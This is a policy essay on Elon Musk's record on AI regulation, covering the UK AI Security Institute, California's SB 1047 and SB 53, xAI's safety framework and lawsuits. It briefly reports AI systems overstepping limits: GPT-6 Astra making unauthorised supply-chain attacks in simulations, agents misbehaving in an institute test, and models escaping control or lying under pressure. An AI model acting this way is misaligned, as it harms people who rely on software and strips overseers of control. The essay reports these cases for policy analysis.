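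All this access depends on goodwill, because the institute cannot compel a company to share a model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not give the institute their new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In October, the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The institute's access therefore depended on the US government as well as on the companies.

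The institute has still raised concerns. On September 28, 2026, its staff reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or services that other people rely on, more often in simulations than the company's earlier models had. The AI Security Institute has also published a report on an incident in which AI agents misbehaved during one of its own tests, which is a sign of candour.

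Without the institute, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI for information like the finding about GPT-6 Astra. But the institute could only report the finding, not order OpenAI to act on it.

On November 29 the institute sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a more general warning. The institute concluded that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced his call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control. He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal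 in 2027.

Musk was partly right that insight is powerful without enforcement, since a technical warning from a small research body reached the head of government and led to a public response within a day. But the response only called for negotiations, and no company had to change anything in the meantime. Burnham's office also published the warning. The institute is independent of the AI companies but not of ministers, and a prime minister who disliked its findings might be slower to publicise them.

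Members of Parliament have reached a similar view of the institute's limits. On November 18, 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* praised the institute's "invaluable work" but listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a release. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a referee is most needed, "when public and company safety assessments differ."

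A British law could fill some of these gaps by making access a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would have less effect on what companies do before they sell a model, because most developers of the best models are in the United States and China. Britain could block the sale of a dangerous model, but it could not stop an American company from training it or using it in the United States.

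## The endorsement of California's SB 1047 in August 2024

On August 26, 2024, Musk wrote on X that California "should probably pass" SB 1047, a state bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. He had been calling for AI regulation for almost ten years but does not seem to have publicly backed a specific bill before. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February, and the state Assembly voted on it two days after Musk's post.

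### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any "covered model," meaning one that took both more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The bill also applied to a company that further trained someone else's covered model, but only if the company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing.

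| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy |
| Before release | Test whether the model could cause a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and add safeguards |
| Every year | Review the plan, send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor |
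| Within 72 hours | Tell the attorney general about any safety incident, such as the theft or escape of a model, that raised the risk of a critical harm |

The safety plan was the most important of these duties. Each company could choose its own precautions but had to describe them precisely enough for an outsider to check whether it had followed them. A company also could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm, a standard that courts would have had to interpret.

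Critical harms came in four kinds:

1. Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that the model helped someone create or use.
2. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
3. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.
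4. Other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The third kind is closest to Musk's fear that people will lose control of AI. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a company would not have been responsible for harm just because its chatbot repeated a chemistry textbook.

A "full shutdown" meant stopping a model's training and shutting down every copy the developer controlled. The developer had to say in its plan when it would do this. Copies that other people had downloaded or stolen did not count, because the developer did not control them. The requirement could therefore have helped if a model misbehaved in the company's own data centre, but not if it had already escaped.

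Under the bill, employees could report dangers to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, and the company could not silence or punish them. This protection covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers, as well as warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill. It addressed an existing problem. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave up his shares in the company to avoid signing an agreement that would have barred him from speaking about it.

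The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. The state could also seek damages and court orders.

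SB 1047 combined a mandatory safety plan with disclosure, outside audits and liability. It did not require a licence, so a company could release a model without any official's approval. This was closer to how NHTSA regulates cars than to how the FAA regulates aircraft, although Musk had more often named the FAA as his model.

### What the August amendments removed

Wiener weakened the bill on August 15, eleven days before Musk's post. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes. According to Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, they included the following:

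- Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new state agency, and gave its main tasks to an existing one.
- Company officers would no longer certify compliance under penalty of perjury.
- The state could no longer seek civil penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor an imminent risk.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, where earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance."
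- They no longer had to specify their safety tests before training began.

A company that tests a model sensibly but misses a hidden danger may have taken reasonable care, even if it cannot assure anyone that the model is safe. Reasonable care is also the usual standard in American injury lawsuits, so judges would have known how to apply it. Quartz reported that Anthropic had recommended some of the changes.

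The first and third changes removed much of what Musk had been asking for since 2017. He had wanted a dedicated agency and rules that applied before a disaster happened. After the amendments, a developer that ignored its safety plan would have faced no fine until somebody was hurt or in imminent danger. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order the company to comply, but Calvin noted that judges grant such orders only when the threatened injury is irreparable. Musk endorsed the weaker version without mentioning what it lacked.

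Part of the agency survived as a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the state's rules for auditors and its updates to the computing threshold. Members would have been barred from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated, a sensible protection against regulatory capture.

### The main supporters and opponents

The bill divided AI companies and scientists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three "godfathers" of modern AI, supported it, while the third, Yann LeCun of Meta, opposed it. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) described Anthropic and Musk as cautious supporters. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs."

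Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth" because AI had progressed so quickly. In a statement included in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, he said that nobody forty years earlier, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would come. Wiener's best argument was that the largest companies had already promised to take most of the precautions in the bill. The public needed a law in case those companies didn't mean it, and the law would be little burden to them if they did.

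The *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) warned California's leaders that AI companies might create systems that could carry out unprecedented cyberattacks or help make biological weapons. Its signatories had joined OpenAI to work on safety, so they knew more about the company's precautions than most outside critics.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21 and said it supported federal regulation. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a clear federal framework would keep the United States ahead of rivals such as China, and the company thought a state law could drive talent away. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) also called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal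 efforts.

A single national rule would be better than fifty different ones, and Wiener agreed. But he replied that Congress had a very poor record of regulating technology, and that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of his bill. More than two years later, Congress still has no law on frontier models, which supports his first point. The threat to leave was weak for the reason Musk gave the governors in 2017. The bill defined a developer by what it trained and did not require it to be in California, so moving the office to another state would not obviously have helped.

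Opponents worried most about open models. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, feared that a model's original developer might be liable for what other people did with it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "more hurtful than helpful." LeCun said it would "essentially kill open source AI."

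The August amendments only partly relieved developers of responsibility for models that others had modified. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on retraining a covered model became responsible for the resulting model, and the original developer was liable only if its own model had materially helped to cause the harm. But removing the safeguards from an open model usually costs far less than $10 million, and the original developer still had to take reasonable care about modifications below that threshold.

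This was a real burden on Meta, but it was also the point of the bill. If a stranger can cheaply turn a model into an adviser on biological weapons, the developer should consider that before releasing it, because nobody can recall the copies. Developers may also be able to reduce the danger, since *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering training data can give open models safeguards that are harder to remove. LeCun's prediction was too strong, because the bill did not ban open models and few were near the threshold. Still, the bill might have kept some of the most capable ones closed.

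### "Tough call" and "probably"

Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* printed Musk's two-sentence post in full. He wrote, "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," and said that, all things considered, he thought California should "probably" pass the bill. He added that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, and compared such regulation to the rules for other products and technologies that pose a "potential risk to the public."

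Musk did not say why the call was tough. One difficulty was that the bill would apply to xAI. Another was that endorsing it would upset some people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had invested in xAI that spring, opposed the bill. Musk had also endorsed Donald Trump for president in July, and the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI.

Musk said California should "probably" pass SB 1047 and described AI only as a "potential risk to the public," milder language than in 2018, when he told an audience that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes." He had usually left the remedy vague, but this time he named a bill with penalties and deadlines. Even hedged, this was a firmer commitment than his emphatic support for a referee, because anyone could read the bill and work out what it would do to his company.

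The endorsement also departed from Musk's usual position that policymakers should learn about AI before overseeing it. In July 2023 he had suggested they spend a few years doing so. SB 1047 would have imposed duties from the start while the state learned from audits and incident reports. That was a better design than his, because officials could have acted before they understood everything. Musk did not explain whether he had changed his mind or mention any provision of the bill, and there is no sign that he testified for it.

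### The claim of more than twenty years

If Musk had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years by August 2024, he must have begun before August 2004. SpaceX was then two years old, and he had joined Tesla's board that April. He is not known to have asked for rules on AI in any speech, interview or letter from that time.

Musk's post endorsing the bill said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, but the record begins much later. His worry about AI seems to have started with a conversation with Hassabis in 2012. He first publicly called for oversight at MIT in October 2014, less than ten years before the post, and he said then only that he was "increasingly inclined" to favour some.

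The evidence supports about half the period for which Musk claimed to have advocated AI regulation, but Fox Business and Quartz both printed his figure without questioning it. He may have counted private conversations, confused an early interest in AI with a wish to regulate it, or got the number wrong. He has often said that he thought about AI as a student, among other things that would shape humanity's future.

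The exaggeration was unnecessary, because the documented record was already much older than xAI.

### Whether xAI's next model would have been covered

On September 2, a week after the endorsement, Musk announced that xAI had brought a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors online in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Fortune (2024), xAI had built the cluster, called Colossus, to train its next model, Grok 3. Musk had said that training in Memphis started on July 22, though Data Center Dynamics noted that it was unclear how much of the cluster was running. When he endorsed the bill, he therefore knew roughly how much computing power xAI would use.

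A short calculation shows how soon such a cluster would cross the bill's threshold. It needs four inputs:

- The number of processors is 100,000, from Musk's announcement.
- Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Nvidia's figure, which *Deep Ignorance* cites, is 989 trillion for the number format commonly used in training.
- Large clusters achieve about 40% of that peak, because processors spend time waiting for data and for each other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38% to 43% for Meta's training runs on 8,192 to 16,384 of the same processors.
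- An hour on one processor costs about $2. This is the least certain input.

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The cluster performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.
2. It reaches 10^26 operations after 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
3. In that time it uses 100,000 × 694 hours, or about 69 million processor-hours.
4. At $2 an hour, the computing is worth about $139 million.

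A month of training would therefore have put a model over both limits. The bill valued computing at average market prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer. Cheah found in *$2 H100s* that small amounts of time on these processors cost $1 to $2 an hour in August 2024, while large clusters could still cost $2.90 or more. At $2.90, the same run would cost about $201 million. It would cost less than $100 million only at a price below about $1.44.

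Better efficiency would also reduce the cost. *Deep Ignorance* reports reaching 56% of peak speed, though with only 128 processors. At that rate, and at $2 an hour per processor, a run of 10^26 operations would cost almost exactly $100 million. A company could therefore have disputed whether the bill covered a model that barely crossed the threshold.

Grok 3 was well above the bill's threshold. R&D World reported that it used around 200 million processor-hours, which would be worth $400 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. Musk said Grok 3's main training run took ten times as much computing as Grok 2's, according to Tom's Hardware, which would put it at about 3.0 × 10^26.

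| Basis for the Grok 3 estimate | Operations | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million processor-hours at 40% of peak speed | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 |
| Ten times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |

All three figures depend partly on public statements by Musk and xAI, and Epoch AI calls the company's statements "often vague." But Grok 3 would fall outside SB 1047 only if even the lowest figure were nearly three times too high.

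The bill would almost certainly have covered Grok 3, though perhaps not with every duty. California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after they pass, and Musk said in early January 2025 that the main training run had finished. The duties developers had to meet before training might therefore have taken effect too late. xAI released the model in February 2025, so the duty to test it before release and the ban on releasing it with an unreasonable risk would have applied. The yearly audits would have begun in 2026.

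### Consistency or advantage over OpenAI

Musk posted his endorsement five days after OpenAI declared its opposition to the bill, and in the same month he sued the company for the second time. Critics had already accused him of using the 2023 pause letter to hold OpenAI back. Supporting SB 1047 had an obvious benefit for him even if the bill failed, because it made OpenAI look insincere. Altman had promised Musk in 2015 that their laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation," and in 2023 he had asked Congress for a licensing agency.

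A commercial advantage for xAI is harder to see, because in some ways the bill would have burdened it more than its rivals. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok 3 was the first model in its data to pass 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, is only 6.4 × 10^25. If these figures are right, xAI would have been the first company to have a covered model, and OpenAI would have had more time to prepare.

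OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also published safety plans by then, while xAI had not. Under SB 1047, courts would have had to consider whether a developer's plan was worse than those of companies with comparable models. After an accident, xAI would have compared badly unless it caught up quickly.

Some features of the bill favoured xAI over particular rivals. Meta had the most to lose from the rules on modified copies, because it gave away its best models. xAI had released its first Grok model openly in March 2024, but it did not depend on doing so. Unlike the pause letter, the bill would not have stopped a newcomer from catching up, since a company spending $400 million on one training run could easily afford an auditor.

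Musk had announced in July that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, and xAI's Colossus supercomputer was in Tennessee. Operating outside California probably would not have exempted xAI from SB 1047, because the bill's definition of a developer had no location test. Courts might have excluded companies with no connection to the state, but xAI offered Grok to Californians through X.

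Musk also risked more by endorsing the bill than by signing the pause letter. He said he had expected the letter to be futile, whereas SB 1047 had passed the state Senate in May by 32 votes to 1 and could have become law within weeks. With computing worth $400 million, xAI could have faced a penalty of up to $40 million for a violation that hurt people and up to $120 million for a repeat, in addition to any damages.

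Musk's long record of calling for AI regulation explains his support for the bill better than rivalry does, though rivalry may help explain why he announced it that week. Both motives gave him reason to endorse the bill, so the post doesn't show which mattered more. The post is evidence against the claim that he wanted rules only for other people, because the bill would have applied to his own next product.

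### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28. Ghaffary (2024) reported a count of 41 to 9 that evening, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49 to 15, and the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives 48 to 16. Assembly members can add or change votes after the first count if the result stays the same, which probably explains most of the difference. The Senate approved the amended bill the next day, by 29 to 9 according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from his office, or 30 to 9 according to the encyclopedia article.

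Musk's post does not seem to have decided the Assembly vote. The 41 votes were exactly the majority a bill needs in the 80-seat chamber, but the final margin was more than 30 votes, and no legislator seems to have credited him with changing their mind. The Senate voted on the bill in May and again after his post, when the bill had fewer supporters and more opponents.

Wiener's announcements of the two votes cited Hinton and Bengio, and the second also cited public polling, but neither mentioned Musk. This is weak evidence that Musk's endorsement had little influence, because a San Francisco Democrat had little reason to advertise the support of a man who was campaigning for Trump. Hetzner called Musk a "powerful voice at a critical juncture," and Musk's support may have made it harder to dismiss the bill as hostile to technology. It did not persuade Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill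 in September.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave the state both a reason to regulate them and a reason to fear driving them away. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, made three main objections:

1. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, so the public could get "a false sense of security."
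2. It ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
3. It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The bill did have the gap described in the first objection. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations in the threshold, but not removed the $100 million minimum. A model trained only on biology for less than that amount might have been very dangerous and still fallen outside the law. But this was a reason to add smaller models to the bill, and the veto left the large ones without rules too.

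Whether a model is used in a high-risk setting is a good test for some harms. A model that helps a company decide whom to hire needs more scrutiny than one that suggests recipes, and Etzioni made a similar case in 2017 for regulating uses of AI. The test works badly for the harms in SB 1047, because they depend on what a model can do. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon would not ask a system that a hospital had registered for critical decisions, and an ordinary chatbot could be enough.

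On the third objection, a law based on better evidence would be preferable, but companies held most of the evidence. The tests, audits and incident reports in SB 1047 would have produced some of it. Wiener rejected the objection outright, saying that leading AI experts had helped to write the bill. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he also complained that the governor's message meant the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far," and that Newsom's office had not offered this advice while there was time to change the text.

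Although Newsom disagreed with Musk about the bill, he accepted the main argument that Musk had made to the governors in Providence. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur," Newsom wrote, and he said that California might need to act alone if Congress did not act.

The governor asked a group of experts to propose new guardrails. According to Fortune (2024), he wanted Fei-Fei Li to lead the group. Li, a Stanford computer scientist with her own AI start-up, had vocally opposed SB 1047. The group's work led to a law on the same kind of models a year later, although her appointment had looked like a victory for the companies that fought the bill.

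### How SB 53 differs

Wiener also wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It has been in force since January 2026. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented SB 53 as enacting the expert group's recommendations.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
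| Safety plan | Published with redactions, and good enough to amount to reasonable care | Published, with the company describing its own approach |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No general ban |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
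| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million for each violation, even if nobody is hurt |

Both bills included protections for whistleblowers. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have required a company's precautions to be reasonable, whereas SB 53 requires the company to explain its precautions and follow them. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill prescribed no particular standards. A company can therefore comply with a poor plan if it publishes and follows it, although journalists, customers and competitors can then read the plan.

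SB 53 is stricter than the amended SB 1047 in one respect, because it lets the state fine a company for hiding an incident or ignoring its own plan even if no one has yet been harmed. But a $1 million fine is only 0.25% of the $400 million of computing used for Grok 3, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a large developer.

Newsom signed a law with the same computing threshold he had criticized in 2024. The threshold made more sense for disclosure duties, because a company loses little by publishing a document unnecessarily. It will also cover more companies over time. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue condition exempts small developers from the heavier duties, but not xAI, because the law counts affiliates' revenue and xAI is now part of SpaceX.

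## How Musk's companies acted when rules applied to them

On September 17, 2024, three weeks after Musk endorsed SB 1047, the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for breaking the terms of its launch licences. Musk threatened to sue. Critics could take the dispute as a sign that he doesn't practise what he advocates. He might also sincerely want some rules and dislike others, or have changed his mind since his speeches on AI regulation. A company can also contest a fine without wanting to abolish the rules or the agency that enforces them.

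### SpaceX and the FAA

In 2017 Musk cited Boeing as proof that companies can operate under strict regulation. The FAA regulates both Boeing and SpaceX. SpaceX's launch licences cover particular buildings and procedures, and the company needs the agency's approval to change them. The FAA (2024) alleged that SpaceX requested changes in 2023 but launched twice without waiting for approval.

| Launch | Alleged violation | Proposed fine |
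|---|---|---|
| June 2023, Indonesian satellite | Used a new launch control room without approval | $175,000 |
| June 2023, same launch | Skipped the readiness poll of the launch team two hours before liftoff | $175,000 |
| July 2023, EchoStar satellite | Used a new propellant farm (a site with fuel tanks) without approval | $283,009 |

Sources differ on why the FAA sought to fine SpaceX. Central Florida Public Media (2024) reported that the propellant itself was unapproved, but according to *FAA plans to fine SpaceX $630,000 for alleged launch violations*, the problem was the new site. The same article quotes Musk's promise to sue the agency for "regulatory overreach." He called the announcement "More lawfare," meaning the use of law as a weapon (Einhorn, 2024), and alleged "improper, politically motivated behavior" (Kan, 2024).

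The charge that the FAA acted against SpaceX for political reasons has little support. Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, when the FAA was part of the Biden administration. But the agency had already proposed fining SpaceX $175,000 in February 2023 because the company had launched without first sending it data on possible collisions in orbit (FAA, 2023).

SpaceX had a better argument about delay. That week it rejected the allegations in a letter to Congress, and said publicly that the FAA lacked the resources to review licences on time and spent what it had on matters unrelated to public safety. A week earlier it had complained that the agency was holding up its Starship rocket. A slow regulator can hold a company back without making anyone safer. But the complaint is weaker for the propellant farm, because SpaceX requested that change in the same month as the launch, which left the FAA only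 a few weeks to review the safety of the fuel tanks.

Musk attacked the FAA's decisions and motives but did not oppose its existence. He also called for its administrator, Michael Whitaker, to resign, which would have left the agency in place. The dispute is therefore compatible with Musk's claim to Sunak that he disagreed with less than 1% of the regulations on his companies.

SpaceX's alleged conduct is harder to reconcile with what Musk wanted for AI. In 2017 he wanted a regulator that would make every AI developer pause until the regulator was satisfied, and a licence works only if the company waits for permission. If the FAA was right, SpaceX requested changes and went ahead before the agency approved them. An AI developer that did the same would ask to change its safety tests and release the model before officials replied. The episode is only moderate evidence of inconsistency about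 obeying a licensing regulator, because SpaceX disputed the allegations and the changes were small.

### Tesla and NHTSA

Tesla fought its regulator less openly. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in August 2021 after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and widened the investigation in June 2022. In a chronology quoted by AutoInformed, Tesla wrote that it answered extensive requests for information "in full cooperation." Tesla and the agency met several times between October 16 and December 4, 2023, to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions and a possible recall.

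On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled almost every car it had sold in the United States. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect, which was that Autopilot's controls could fail to stop drivers from misusing it, for instance by not watching the road. A spokesperson for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that Tesla's means of keeping drivers engaged were inadequate. Tesla recalled the cars to resolve the agency's investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis."

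Tesla was contesting a decision while accepting the regulator's authority. Its cooperation is weaker evidence that it welcomed regulation, because NHTSA could have ordered a recall if the company had refused. Musk's main public objection to recalls that year was that the word "recall" was outdated for software that a car can download overnight.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 repaired vehicles, or 98.8% of those recalled, but whether the remedy worked is less certain. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarized the investigation in April 2024, and the agency then opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate, listing 20 crashes. The remedy included a setting that made drivers less likely to think Autopilot was still steering after they had overridden it. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA described this setting as optional, so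 a driver who needed it could leave it off.

Tesla's record on crash reports bears more directly on Musk's ideas about AI, because he wants government to learn first and regulate later, and regulators learn from companies' reports. NHTSA's 2021 order gave companies one to five days to report the crashes it covered. In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry because Tesla had sent many reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. That may be true, and it would mean that Tesla had not refused to report. But given Musk's position, the company should have noticed that its reports were missing.

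### What xAI promised at Seoul and what it published

On May 21, 2024, xAI and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below that level, and describe its tests. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

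SB 1047 would have made these precautions compulsory three months later, but at the time no one could fine a company for ignoring them. They are therefore a good test of how much Musk's company would do for safety voluntarily.

xAI published an eight-page draft in time for the Paris summit. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, so it did not cover Grok 3, which the company released a week later. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and released Grok 4 in July, without the safety report that leading laboratories usually publish with a new model. The full framework and a report on Grok 4 appeared on August 20, six weeks after the release and six months after the Seoul deadline. Several other signatories published nothing by the deadline, so xAI was not the worst of them.

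The August framework had numerical limits, which many companies' plans lacked. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about dangerous biology and chemistry. The company chose to test for loss of control, the danger Musk had stressed since 2014, by pressuring a model to make false statements. The model would pass if it was dishonest less than half the time.

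xAI's standard is weak because a model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass, and a model that is honest in a test may still act against its developer's wishes elsewhere. xAI published the number, so outsiders can at least criticize it.

Outside reviewers rated xAI badly. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped to fund, graded seven AI companies in July 2025 and gave xAI a D. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential risks. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how companies manage risk, gave xAI 18% and Anthropic 35% that month. Both ratings came before xAI's full framework, but the institute gave xAI another D in December. Such grades depend on what the reviewers choose to measure and favor companies that publish a lot, but the institute had little reason to be unfair to a former donor.

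Inexperience explains some of this, since xAI was only about 14 months old when it signed. But by early 2025 it had trained one of the world's largest models and could have afforded a few more safety staff. This conduct is the strongest evidence on record of a gap between Musk's words and his companies' practice, because the commitments dealt with the risks he cared about most and xAI could write its own rules for them. Musk had justified founding xAI by promising to build AI more safely than others, but outsiders ranked it below its main competitors.

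### Which AI laws xAI accepted and which it fought

xAI has not treated all AI rules alike.

| Rule | Main subject | Response |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Catastrophic harm | Musk endorsed it |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Catastrophic harm | xAI signed in 2025 |
| EU code of practice, transparency and copyright chapters | Technical documentation and copyright | xAI did not sign |
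| California's AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | xAI sued in December 2025 |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | Discrimination in decisions such as hiring | xAI sued in April 2026 |

The European Union published its code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters, and Meta refused to sign any. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright terms went too far. xAI must still meet the duties covered by the chapters it didn't sign, because they are in the Act itself, but it has to show in some other way that it complies. Signing the safety chapter likewise added little to what the Act already required of it.

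AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system available in California. In its complaint, xAI called this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In its court motion, xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment as applied to the company, took its property in violation of the Fifth, and was invalid on its face under the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause. xAI's speech claim is that the state cannot force a company to say things about its products, and its property claim is that a secret loses its value once the owner has to publish it.

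On March 5, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-data disclosure law while xAI's case went on. He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry," according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). California's justice department called the ruling a "key win," Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported. But the law firm Jones Walker noted that the judge had found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, filed a brief opposing xAI's speech claim.

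Musk's position does not strictly conflict with xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, California's AI training data transparency law. He wanted officials to gain insight into dangerous AI, and a public list of data sources mostly helps authors, artists and people worried about their privacy. Confidential reports to a regulator would also protect xAI's methods. Still, AB 2013 requires very little. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls it "modest on its face" but considers the case worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews. Musk told Sunak that a referee who could inform the public would be "very powerful." A broad ruling for xAI on compelled speech could make it harder for any state to require companies to publish safety information.

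Colorado's law is more demanding. It requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, and it covers decisions on jobs, housing, credit and insurance. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a violation can cost up to $20,000. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, on four main grounds, which Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists:

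1. It compels speech and discriminates between viewpoints, in violation of the First Amendment.
2. It regulates companies outside Colorado and burdens trade between states.
3. Its key provisions are too vague.
4. It violates the guarantee of equal protection.

xAI's most ambitious argument against Colorado's AI law concerns speech. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported that the company described developing a model as an "expressive act." On this view, requiring a developer to change a model's training or instructions is like requiring an author to rewrite a book. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quoted the company's complaint that developers must "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems."

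xAI was not alone in its objections. The US Justice Department joined the case on its side. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had doubts about the law even when he signed it, HR Dive reported, and the state had already postponed it from February to June 30, 2026. Enforcement then paused while xAI sought an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

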